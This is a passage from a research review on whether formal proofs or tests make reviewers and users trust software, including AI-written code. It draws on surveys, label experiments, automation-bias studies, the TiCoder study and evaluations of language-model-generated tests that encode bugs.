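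When the researchers asked respondents for one change to their team's guidelines, 57 of the 171 usable answers included proposals for evidence suited to the type of change, such as performance measurements or a plan for undoing a database migration. Another 24 included proposals to keep AI-written changes narrow and reviewable, for example by stating explicitly what a refactoring must preserve. Such a statement is close to a formal specification, but the researchers don't report anyone asking for a proof of it.

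### No answer option for a proof

None of the answer options that the two papers describe mentions a proof or a formal specification, so none fits a respondent who would have approved a change because Lean had accepted a proof. The papers don't print the whole questionnaire, which the researchers published separately, but their results include no figure for proofs.

The move away from tests therefore isn't evidence that reviewers are moving towards proofs, or that they would reject them. Few respondents used the option to write in their own answer. On what makes them approve code, 11 people commented on human-written code and 14 on AI-written code, and the researchers' summary of those comments doesn't mention proofs. This suggests that proofs don't readily come to mind, which is unsurprising because most projects don't have any. It is weak evidence of how reviewers would react if they were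 given one.

The preference for personal reasoning could have two explanations, with different implications for whether reviewers would trust proofs more than tests. Reviewers may want to understand the code before they take responsibility for it. A proof of several thousand lines would then help no more than tests do, and they would still read the code. Alternatively, they may reason through the critical cases only because they doubt that the tests cover them. A proof that covers every case would then make that reasoning unnecessary, as long as they trust its specification. A future survey could distinguish these explanations by adding an option such as "a machine-checked proof of a specification that I have read" and asking whether the reviewer would still read the code.

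### What practitioners write in public

Questionnaires cover only the subjects that researchers thought of, so public discussions are a useful complement. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads that mentioned code review. After removing irrelevant ones, they drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. The sample is made up of documents, not people, and one Reddit thread can contain dozens of opinions.

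Language models labelled passages in the sample with short descriptions, each attached to a quotation. The researchers then turned thousands of these labels into a theory of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, mostly by hand. The factors include neither tests nor proofs. Programmers certainly discuss tests, so the absence of proofs mainly reflects how broad the categories are.

The theory suggests why reviewers may not do what they say. Practitioners report that AI produces more code than people can review, so reviewers read it less carefully. One said of an engineer facing 200 AI-written pull requests in a single work cycle, "they're skimming, not reading". Under enough pressure, a reviewer who believes in reasoning through every critical case may only have time for the first few. Clean, conventional-looking code also makes reviewers less alert, although some compensate by becoming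 more suspicious. The Saskatchewan respondents mostly describe becoming more suspicious.

A heavy workload could lead reviewers to favour proofs if they only had to read a short specification. It could also lead a tired reviewer to skip the specification once the checker had accepted the proof. Agarwal and colleagues offer no evidence on either possibility. They present their theory as a set of claims for others to test, and warn that their sources include advocacy by vendors and perhaps AI-written text.

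### Experts who already believe in formal methods

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked about formal methods directly, but its respondents were specialists. It invited 170 prominent people in the field, and 130 answered. The survey defined formal methods broadly as mathematical techniques for specifying, developing and verifying hardware and software. That includes machine-checked proofs, but also lighter techniques such as automated searches for certain kinds of bug.

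Of the respondents, 92.3% said that formal methods can definitely improve safety, and 81.5% said the same about software quality. The respondents specialize in formal methods, so these figures would overstate enthusiasm among programmers in general.

The experts' reservations are more informative because they run against the experts' own interests. Of those surveyed, 37.7% said that people can "definitely" or "probably" design trustworthy systems without formal methods. In fifteen comments, experts gave examples of systems, such as aircraft, that people generally trust although their designers did not use formal methods. Others replied that a system deserves trust only if somebody can justify its reliability objectively. They disagreed partly because the first group used "trustworthy" to mean that a system has a good record in use, and the second to mean that there is a good argument for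 its reliability.

In comments on a related question about assessing quality, some respondents named systems that people consider reliable without such an assessment, including the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. So even people who trust proofs may trust the software that checks them because of its design and long use.

Respondents were more cautious about practical value. Only 26.9% thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry, while 67.7% thought they were ready for limited use. Most expected the benefits to outweigh the costs, with 58.5% expecting this in the medium and long term and 15.4% expecting an immediate profit.

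The experts could select up to 12 obstacles to wider use from a long list. They most often chose engineers' lack of training (71.5%), and 63.8% chose the steep learning curve. Only 13.1% said that other approaches to software quality work better. Language models have since taken over much of the proof writing, which should make the learning curve less of an obstacle. The lack of training matters more for reviewers, because somebody who can't read a formal specification has to take its meaning on trust.

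Garavel and colleagues did not ask whether the experts would approve a particular program because of its proof, or prefer a proof to a good test suite. Their results also can't show how working reviewers or lay users of verified products regard proofs.

### Who answers, and what they do afterwards

The Saskatchewan researchers gathered 3,873 email addresses of developers from public projects and also advertised on LinkedIn. They can't calculate a response rate because they don't know how many people saw the advertisement. Even if all 261 responses had come by email, they would amount to less than 7% of the addresses. People with strong feelings about AI-written code had more reason than others to complete a long questionnaire about it, so the percentages could be too high or too low for reviewers as a whole. Three-quarters of the invited formal methods experts replied, but they were hand-picked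 and may not be representative.

Anonymous surveys also make it hard to tell who is answering. *Weak programmers need not apply, LLMs welcome!* describes how payment attracts bots and professional survey-takers, and how screening questions about programming can exclude real developers. Respondents to the Saskatchewan survey were unpaid, which removes the main incentive to cheat. The survey had no checks for inattentive or automated answers, but nearly all respondents wrote a substantive reply to at least one open question.

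A more basic limitation is that survey answers are only descriptions of behaviour. Records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, show some of it directly. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones, which suggests that reviewers became more careful. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether independent review is more or less common for agent-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

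*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that pull requests written with AI receive significantly less feedback than those written by people alone. Reviewers who comment less may still require more evidence. Of the Saskatchewan respondents, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, yet the same respondents ranked writing feedback lower among their activities when AI had written the code. A reviewer who runs the program and silently rejects it also leaves few comments. The records show how much reviewers wrote and how quickly they approved, but rarely whether a passing test persuaded them.

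Experiments can keep the code the same and change only what reviewers know about it. In the experiment with 385 developers, labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

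## Experiments on trust in automation and in the label "formally verified"

Two research teams have told members of the public that a product was proved correct and recorded their reactions. In one study, most people said the proof would make them more willing to use the product. In the other, people who were told about a proof reported no more trust than people who were told nothing.

### A "mathematically correct" password manager

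In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) surveyed 200 people about password managers, programs that generate and store passwords. Most people don't know the term "formal verification", so the researchers described the product as "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Participants rated seven factors separately, and the table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed that each would make them more willing to use a password manager.

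| Factor | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0 |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5 |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5 |
| Free | 78.0 |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5 |
| Support materials such as tutorials | 73.5 |
| Inexpensive | 69.0 |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to test whether participants would endorse anything that sounded good, and about three-quarters of them did. Participants had no way of knowing the group was made up, and it would be sensible to want a certificate from a real security body. Still, much of the 86.5% may reflect approval of any reassuring phrase.

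The proof scored ten percentage points higher than the invented certificate, a difference of 20 people. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two factors rated by the same 200 people. But seven factors make 21 pairs, so some will differ by chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between most pairs.

The wording also favoured the proof. Participants read that a product's features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", so to disagree, they had to say that trustworthy features wouldn't make them more willing to use a password manager.

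When the researchers asked for reasons, 67 people mentioned mathematics, including one who answered "because mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security, and one expected a verified password manager to create more secure passwords. A proof that the generator follows the user's rules doesn't guarantee this, because it still holds when the rules ask for four lowercase letters. Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* that users need to understand that a formally verified product might still be vulnerable.

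Participants also read about failures that verification might prevent, and said whether each would make them stop using a password manager. If other people gained access to the stored passwords, 96% said they would stop. If the generator ignored a request to include numbers, 54.5% said they would. Carreira and colleagues infer that users value the guarantees of formal verification. The answers show which failures people fear most, but not that people want a proof in particular, because good testing also prevents many failures.

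Before the survey, the team ran a pilot with 15 people from their own network. Ten used a version of the password manager Bitwarden with a green icon next to the features that could be verified. Nobody had verified these features, and the researchers told participants that some were not fully implemented. Six of the ten correctly named the password generator and the storage as the verified parts. Three thought the whole product was verified, and one couldn't say. One of the three explained, "I saw the icon in several places".

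Ten people are far too few to estimate how common this mistake is. But the same mistake is plausible in code review, where a reviewer who sees a green tick next to three functions may assume that the code connecting them is verified too.

### A robot financial adviser

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros. (The abstract gives the sum as 10,000, but participants could invest any amount up to 100,000.) Participants were randomly assigned to four groups and decided how much to hand over to an adviser. Three groups got an AI adviser called FinBot. One of these was told nothing about its quality, another that the well-known German agency TÜV had certified it, and the third that it had been formally proved to work correctly. The fourth group got a trained human adviser.

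| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, proved correct | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Felt understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Median investment (euros) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 62,500 |
| Mean investment (euros) | 51,673 | 54,454 | 56,020 | 59,696 |
| Invested nothing (%) | 5.4 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

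The proof did not raise reported trust. The three FinBot groups differed so little that chance easily explains the differences.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three FinBot groups, either in mean investment (p = .538) or in a test based on ranks (p = .417). The median investment was 65,000 euros with a proof and 50,000 without, but many participants chose round sums such as 50,000 or 80,000 euros. When answers cluster like this, a few people moving from one round number to the next can shift the median by thousands of euros. The means differ by only about 4,300 euros. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference, based on the spread of investments in the whole sample, runs from 3,000 euros less with a proof to 12,000 euros more, so the results are consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

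The assurances clearly affected only one measure in the table, how well people felt they understood FinBot. It was higher among people who heard about the proof than among people who heard nothing. Tausch and colleagues welcome this, because people who know what a system can do are less likely to misuse it. But participants had learned only that somebody had proved FinBot correct, not how it chose investments, so they may have overestimated their understanding.

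Several features of the experiment could have hidden an effect of proofs on trust. The money was imaginary, and the explanation of the proof was only a few sentences long and came with a disclaimer that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in FinBot's work. Participants also answered questions about their investment preferences, which FinBot had supposedly been proved to respect, but everyone then saw the same portfolio description, which included cryptocurrencies. This gave cautious investors in the proof group some reason to doubt the proof.

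The researchers' own example of a specification is a good reminder of why such doubts can be reasonable. In words, they want FinBot to recommend low-risk portfolios to risk-averse clients, and to recommend riskier ones *only* to clients who explicitly accept risk. With brackets added for clarity, their formula is:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

Here x is what the client enters, f(x) is FinBot's recommendation, and the arrow means "if … then". The second half allows risky portfolios for clients who seek risk, but it doesn't forbid them for anyone else. FinBot could recommend pure cryptocurrency to a client who is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking and still satisfy the formula. To match the "only" in the verbal description, the implication would have to be reversed, so that if FinBot recommends a high-risk portfolio, then the client is risk-seeking.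 Participants never saw the formula, but a proof that FinBot satisfies it would have earned FinBot the same label.

### No comparison with testing

Neither study can show whether the public trusts proofs more than tests, because neither had a group that heard about software tests and their results. Carreira and colleagues compared a proof with factors such as price and ease of use, and Tausch and colleagues compared it with a certificate, a human adviser and no assurance. The closest was the group with the certified FinBot, who read that an external body had tested it and that it met the necessary standards, but also that this did not ensure it functioned correctly. People who like "mathematically correct" might like "passed ten million tests" just as much, or more, because they know what a test is.

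An experiment could settle whether people trust machine-written proofs more than machine-written tests by giving separate groups the same product with no assurance, with tests, with a proof, or with both, and letting them risk real money on it. The result would apply to customers, who see only a label. It might not hold for code reviewers, because they can read the tests or the theorem, and some would notice that a theorem is trivial.

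The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the password manager survey, people approved of most features on a list of desirable ones. In the FinBot experiment, each person saw only one adviser and had nothing to compare it with. People can want a proof when it is offered as an option, yet give it little thought when judging a particular product.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) examined seals for AI systems. Participants wanted verification more than any other assurance, although they understood verification seals the least. Seals generally did not change how much participants trusted the system, but trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. This suggests that the institution behind a seal can matter more than the method the seal describes.

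Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. Those labels certified AI systems in general, so the result doesn't transfer directly to proofs. In *LeanSide* (2026), students who used a proof-checking tool did not immediately gain confidence when it marked a whole proof as verified.

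A label can also change how much people say they trust a system without much changing how the system influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear. Some saw a warning about this. The more explicit warnings lowered reported trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. If "formally verified" worked the same way in reverse, reviewers would report more trust in proofs but approve code much as before.

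### Complacency, automation bias and the effect of a visible failure

Psychologists have studied for decades how people use automated aids that are usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) described complacency, in which people check an aid less carefully because it seems reliable. For example, a reviewer who has read fifty good specifications might skip the next one. They also described automation bias, the related tendency to follow an aid instead of weighing other evidence. A reviewer shows this bias if they notice that a sorting function returns an empty list but approve it because Lean accepted the proof.

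*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, describes how students can rely on a label instead of checking. The students trusted the expert, whom they knew from tutorials, not the AI model. The risk is that the label stays on the materials even if the expert starts to check less carefully as their number grows. The paper proposes recording who checked what, and when.

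Lean checks the thousandth proof as strictly as the first, but the person who has to read the specifications can become careless as the number of proofs grows. A useful record would therefore name both the person who approved the theorem statement and the program that checked its proof.

Besides calibration, Lee and See were interested in what *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* calls resolution, which is how strongly trust responds to changes in a system's capability. Resolution helps explain why a single label is a poor guide to trust even when it is accurate. The label "formally verified" applies equally to a sorting function with a complete specification and to one that could meet its specification by returning an empty list, so people who see only the label can't adjust their trust to the difference.

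The same review borrows a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy something is, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If a customer trusts a soundly verified password manager because its icon is green, that trust is well-grounded but hardly justified, since the customer would trust a badly specified one with the same icon just as much.

Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In contrast, Logg and colleagues reported that people favour an algorithm's advice over a person's, which is called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and judge their mistakes harshly.

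In the FinBot experiment, participants chose their investments before seeing any adviser succeed or fail, and they invested more with the human, which is weak evidence against algorithm appreciation. Tausch and colleagues describe the significant result as a comparison between the human and all three FinBot groups, but the reported figures fit a comparison with the unassured FinBot alone, where the gap is about 8,000 euros. The gap between the human and all three groups together is about 5,600 euros, which chance could explain more easily.

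Later, half of the participants read that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Reported trust was 1.25 standard deviations lower after a loss than after a gain, a far larger effect than any label had. The researchers found no clear sign that a loss reduced trust more when the adviser was labeled certified or proved. They had expected a larger drop for those advisers because the label would have raised participants' expectations.

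Tausch and colleagues consider it a problem that investment results affected trust so much more than a proof did, because results also depend on markets. But participants had read that an unsuccessful strategy contributed to the loss, so it was reasonable for them to trust the adviser less. A proof that FinBot respects clients' preferences also doesn't guarantee a profit, so a loss is no evidence against it.

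When verified software fails, the cause may lie outside what the theorem covers, or it may be a wrong specification, a wrong model of the machine or, very rarely, a faulty checker. People who can't tell these causes apart may blame proofs in general for an error in one specification.

### Mathematics that impresses people who can't assess it

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether people trust meaningless mathematics. He recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation that made no sense in its new context.

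On average, participants rated an abstract 4.7 points higher if it contained the equation. The effect depended on what they had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Change in rating with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two changes were significant. The effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

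Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training hold mathematics in awe because they can't evaluate it, but he says he didn't test this explanation. The groups with and without training may differ in other ways. The overall effect was modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

A machine-checked proof is a better reason to be impressed than Eriksson's equation, because a checker has accepted the proof. The experiment is more relevant to the theorem statement than to the proof. A customer who sees a formula like FinBot's may take it as a sign of quality without noticing that it permits risky recommendations to the wrong clients.

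Programmers probably resemble the participants with technical degrees, who were not impressed. But many good programmers have never read a Lean theorem, and their technical training may not help much with unfamiliar notation. A researcher quoted by MIT News points out that a specification can have an exact meaning and still be hard to read.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. If so, complacency is not simply a flaw in human nature, and better evidence might reduce it. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to show that an AI system's explanations stop people from accepting its wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about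 as much work as doing the task alone.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilots. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

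In the first experiment, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no difference in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in 25-by-25 mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction. The later experiments supported their account more consistently. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns. They also relied less on them when correct answers earned more money.

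Designers can also make people think harder, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they least preferred and least trusted. A company that chooses its review tools by asking reviewers which ones they like could therefore end up with worse reviews.

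Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion from other people's experiments. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer. Of the 29 tasks in their table, five had explanations that made verification possible, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, and a looser or stricter definition could change these counts.

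They also cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. Similarly, few reviewers will read a proof of several thousand lines, but its length could make the code look carefully checked even if the theorem is trivial.

Measuring over-reliance on proofs also requires a fair definition of it. Many studies count reliance as appropriate if the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by luck. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and an uncertain person 60% of the time, following the system is sensible even when it errs. They would count reliance as appropriate if people relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what they knew. By that standard, a reviewer who carefully reads a specification and misses a subtle error has not necessarily over-relied on the proof, but one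 who approves the code without reading the specification usually has.

### What this predicts for proofs

A highlighted route through a maze resembles a machine-checked proof because either can take a long search to find but is quick to check. Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that lets a computer quickly confirm the answer to a problem that may be very hard to solve. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that the program is wrong, just as a route that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way out.

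Fok and Weld then give the maze three exits, and the AI has to name the one with the shortest route from the start. It draws a route to the exit it names. People can easily confirm that this route is valid, but that doesn't tell them whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that the drawing won't help, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a reviewer who is given a proof of the wrong theorem has good evidence for the answer to a different question.

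They expect people to do better if the AI draws the shortest route to all three exits. That would make the routes easier to compare, but people would still have to trust that each one is the shortest to its exit. Evidence that is easy to check can leave part of the question open, and it takes some thought to notice which part.

The account of Vasconcelos and colleagues can be turned into a rough rule for a reviewer who already has a checked proof and is deciding whether to read its specification. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong, d the chance that reading it would reveal the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worth the effort if

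q × d × L > c

In an invented example, an undetected error in a specification wastes 40 hours of work, and an hour of careful reading catches half of such errors. A reviewer who thinks the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong expects reading to save two hours, so they read it. If the words "formally verified" lower that estimate to 2%, the expected saving falls to 24 minutes and the reviewer skips the specification. If the true chance is 6%, reading would have saved 72 minutes on average, which is more than the hour it takes, so the label led the reviewer to the wrong decision.

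Reviewers make a mistake if they trust the specification because they trust the checker. They can also be too sure they understood a condition they read, which would make d smaller than they think.

The same rule suggests that proofs should reduce over-reliance when a program is long and its specification is short, as with Spiwack's SAT solver. A proof then replaces an exhausting review with a manageable one, much as the highlighted route did in the largest mazes. A proof saves little effort for insertion sort, whose specification is nearly as long as its code. Payroll software with thousands of pay rates may also need a specification that takes as long to read as the code. The maze experiments give no reason to expect a proof to make reviewers more careful with either program, and a reassuring label could make them less careful.

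Tests make checking easier in a different way. A reader can see in seconds, without knowing formal notation, that sorting `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`. Understanding a theorem about sorting can be much harder.

Errors were also easier to spot in the maze experiments than in code review, because they were visible on the screen where the route crossed a wall. One version coloured the route blue after the wall to make the error more obvious. Errors in specifications are often omissions, which can't be highlighted this way. For example, a specification for sorting may omit the requirement that the sorted list be a rearrangement of the original.

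The kind of check that Lahiri describes, which looks for wrong outputs that a specification allows, could reveal such omissions. For the incomplete sorting theorem, a tool could show the reviewer that the theorem allows `[]` as the result of sorting `[3, 1, 2]`. This example takes no more effort to judge than a unit test, and it makes the error obvious.

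## Machine-written tests: what they catch and how people use them

Judging a few examples can help people judge a whole program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). The programmers used TiCoder, the tool that prompts users about inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs.

### Confirming tests before choosing code

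One task in the experiment required a function that returns true if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore, such as `aa_bb`. TiCoder uses a language model to write several candidate functions and several tests. It runs every test on every candidate, then shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them. For example, the user might have to decide whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that returns true for that string.

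Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task had a fixed set of five candidates, four of them wrong, and the programmer had 15 minutes to say which one was correct, if any. The first assistant showed all five candidates immediately. With the second, the programmer first said whether each of two generated tests should pass. With the third, the programmer saw only the inputs of those tests and gave the correct outputs. These two assistants then discarded candidates that contradicted the programmer's answers.

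| | No tests | Confirm or reject tests | State the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Programmers judged the code significantly more accurately when they confirmed or rejected tests than when they had none. Stating outputs gave no significant gain in accuracy. Both versions significantly lowered mental load, and neither significantly changed confidence or time. (The accuracy figures seem to be estimates from a statistical model, since 0.84 isn't a possible share of 15 judgments.)

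Programmers without tests were right less than half as often as those who confirmed tests, but were only slightly less confident. The comparison is rough because there were so few people, but it suggests that programmers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have chosen working code.

Participants found it harder to state an output than to confirm one. Another task called for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone correctly approved a test that showed 0 as the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, but when the test left the answer out, half of the participants answered 3. The displayed answer may have reminded people where the count starts, or they may have accepted it without checking. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might not have caught the mistake if the test had shown 3. On the underscore task, both displayed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected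 them, but one of them had the function return true for `Hello_world`, which has an obvious capital letter.

Mistakes at this stage are serious because TiCoder discards the correct program if the user gives a wrong answer about it. The user then chooses among wrong programs, with some tests that seem to support them.

The experiment probably shows TiCoder at its best. The functions were short, and the researchers chose tests that would each eliminate one or two wrong candidates. Having fewer candidates by itself raised the chance of a correct random guess from 20% among five to 33% among three, but this increase is far too small to explain the whole gain. Most participants were PhD students, although Lahiri later described them as professional developers.

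Later work has mostly raised further questions. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, calls for a comparison between asking users a few targeted questions and having them approve every test. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which users define and refine the tests before a model writes the code, and notes that there is little research on the user's role in this process. Nobody seems to have repeated the TiCoder experiment with current models or larger programs.

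TiCoder also gives its lowest priority to tests on which all the candidates agree, so if every candidate makes the same wrong assumption, the user may never be asked about it. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) gives some reason to think such shared assumptions are common. The researchers removed some requirements from the descriptions of 49 programming problems and turned those requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed over 92% of the visible tests, but 54.5% and 63.5% of their solutions, respectively, passed the visible tests and broke a hidden requirement. The models can't fairly be blamed for missing requirements they weren't given. But they tended to go wrong on the same problems, so drawing more candidates from either model, or from both, wouldn't necessarily produce the disagreement that TiCoder needs.

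### What an AI label changes

In the surveys, most reviewers reported trusting AI-written code less. But in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions of 385 developers. Each developer reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The revision was correct or incorrect, and the code was simple or complex.

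An experiment of this size would probably have detected a large effect of the label, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Reviewers did accept incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. A complicated theorem might have the same effect.

Labelling code as machine-written can change how people read it without changing what they decide about it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before modern AI assistants existed, and the researchers had planted faults in it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, and different participants saw the label on different passages.

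Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage, but made almost no difference for very short ones. Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data didn't support this. When people read code closely, their eyes make short jumps, and the jumps were about as long with the label as without it.

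The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped participants find the planted faults. It could have, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But the label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from using the prompt, not from suspicion.

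Khojah and colleagues gave participants no tests, but some participants brought them up in interviews. One engineer would only glance at AI-written code for something "absolutely stupid" and otherwise "depend on the test cases". Another developer thought tests usually catch human mistakes, but AI-written code might pass them and "still be logically wrong". In an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues describe, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This fits *Plausible Is Not Enough*, where more reviewers said they check the tests of AI-written changes, though fewer approve a change because of them.

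### Tests that expect the bug

Whether reviewers are right to look at the tests depends on where the expected outputs came from. If a model writes tests after reading faulty code, the expected outputs may reflect the fault instead of the intended behaviour.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a widely used Java library. The function `StringUtils.equals` should say whether two pieces of text have the same content. Java can store text in several types of object, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the type shouldn't matter. But the buggy version called Java's own `equals` method for strings, which returns false unless both objects are of type `String`. A model that had read this code wrote a test that amounts to:

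```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The test uses `assertFalse`, so it passes only if the function returns false, as the buggy version does. When somebody fixes the bug, the test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

To find out how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues used 318 Java methods, each with a real buggy version and a fixed one. Eleven models from 2025, two of them in two modes, wrote about eleven tests per method. The researchers ran every test on both versions. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one expects the buggy behavior, and a test that does the opposite reveals the bug. The table gives the average percentage of tests of each kind.

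| What the model saw | Tests that expect the bug | Tests that reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46 | 8.51 |
| Buggy code | 3.84 | 2.98 |
| Buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.80 | 3.17 |
| Only the description | 2.69 | 4.50 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 2.52 |

When given buggy code, the models wrote more tests that asserted the buggy behavior than tests that revealed the bug. On average, a model's tests revealed the bug in only 45 of the 318 methods (14%). Most of the other tests that passed on the buggy code were valid but used inputs for which the bug makes no difference.

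The descriptions also came from a model that had read the buggy code, with instructions to explain each method's purpose without quoting the code. When the test writer was given only the description, its tests revealed bugs in 73 methods, up from 45. Giving it both the description and the code barely helped, so it seems to follow the code whenever it is given the code. Descriptions sometimes repeated the bug, which is one reason the improvement wasn't larger.

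Newer models may do better, but greater skill may not solve the problem. The models that wrote the most revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided ones from buggy code (the correlation between the two percentages was 0.72). A model that is good at working out what code does will also work out what faulty code does. I wouldn't rely heavily on this correlation, since it comes from only 13 model configurations. The bugs also came from human programmers, and a model testing its own code might do better or worse.

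Other experiments have had similar results. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites one in which tests detected about 25% of faults normally, but only 14% when a model had written them from the faulty code. It also notes that older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop record a program's current behaviour on purpose. This suits regression testing, which looks for unintended changes to software that already works, but passing such tests is little reason to approve new code.

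Reviewers can best protect themselves by judging the expected behaviour before reading the code, as with specifications that a model infers from faulty code. This is much easier for the `"abc"` test than for a general theorem, but a reviewer is unlikely to do it for thousands of tests.

### Patches that pass good tests

Maintainers may turn down code that passes its tests even when people wrote the tests and the expected outputs are correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). It took AI-written patches for real problems in three open-source Python projects. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to decide whether a patch has solved a problem.

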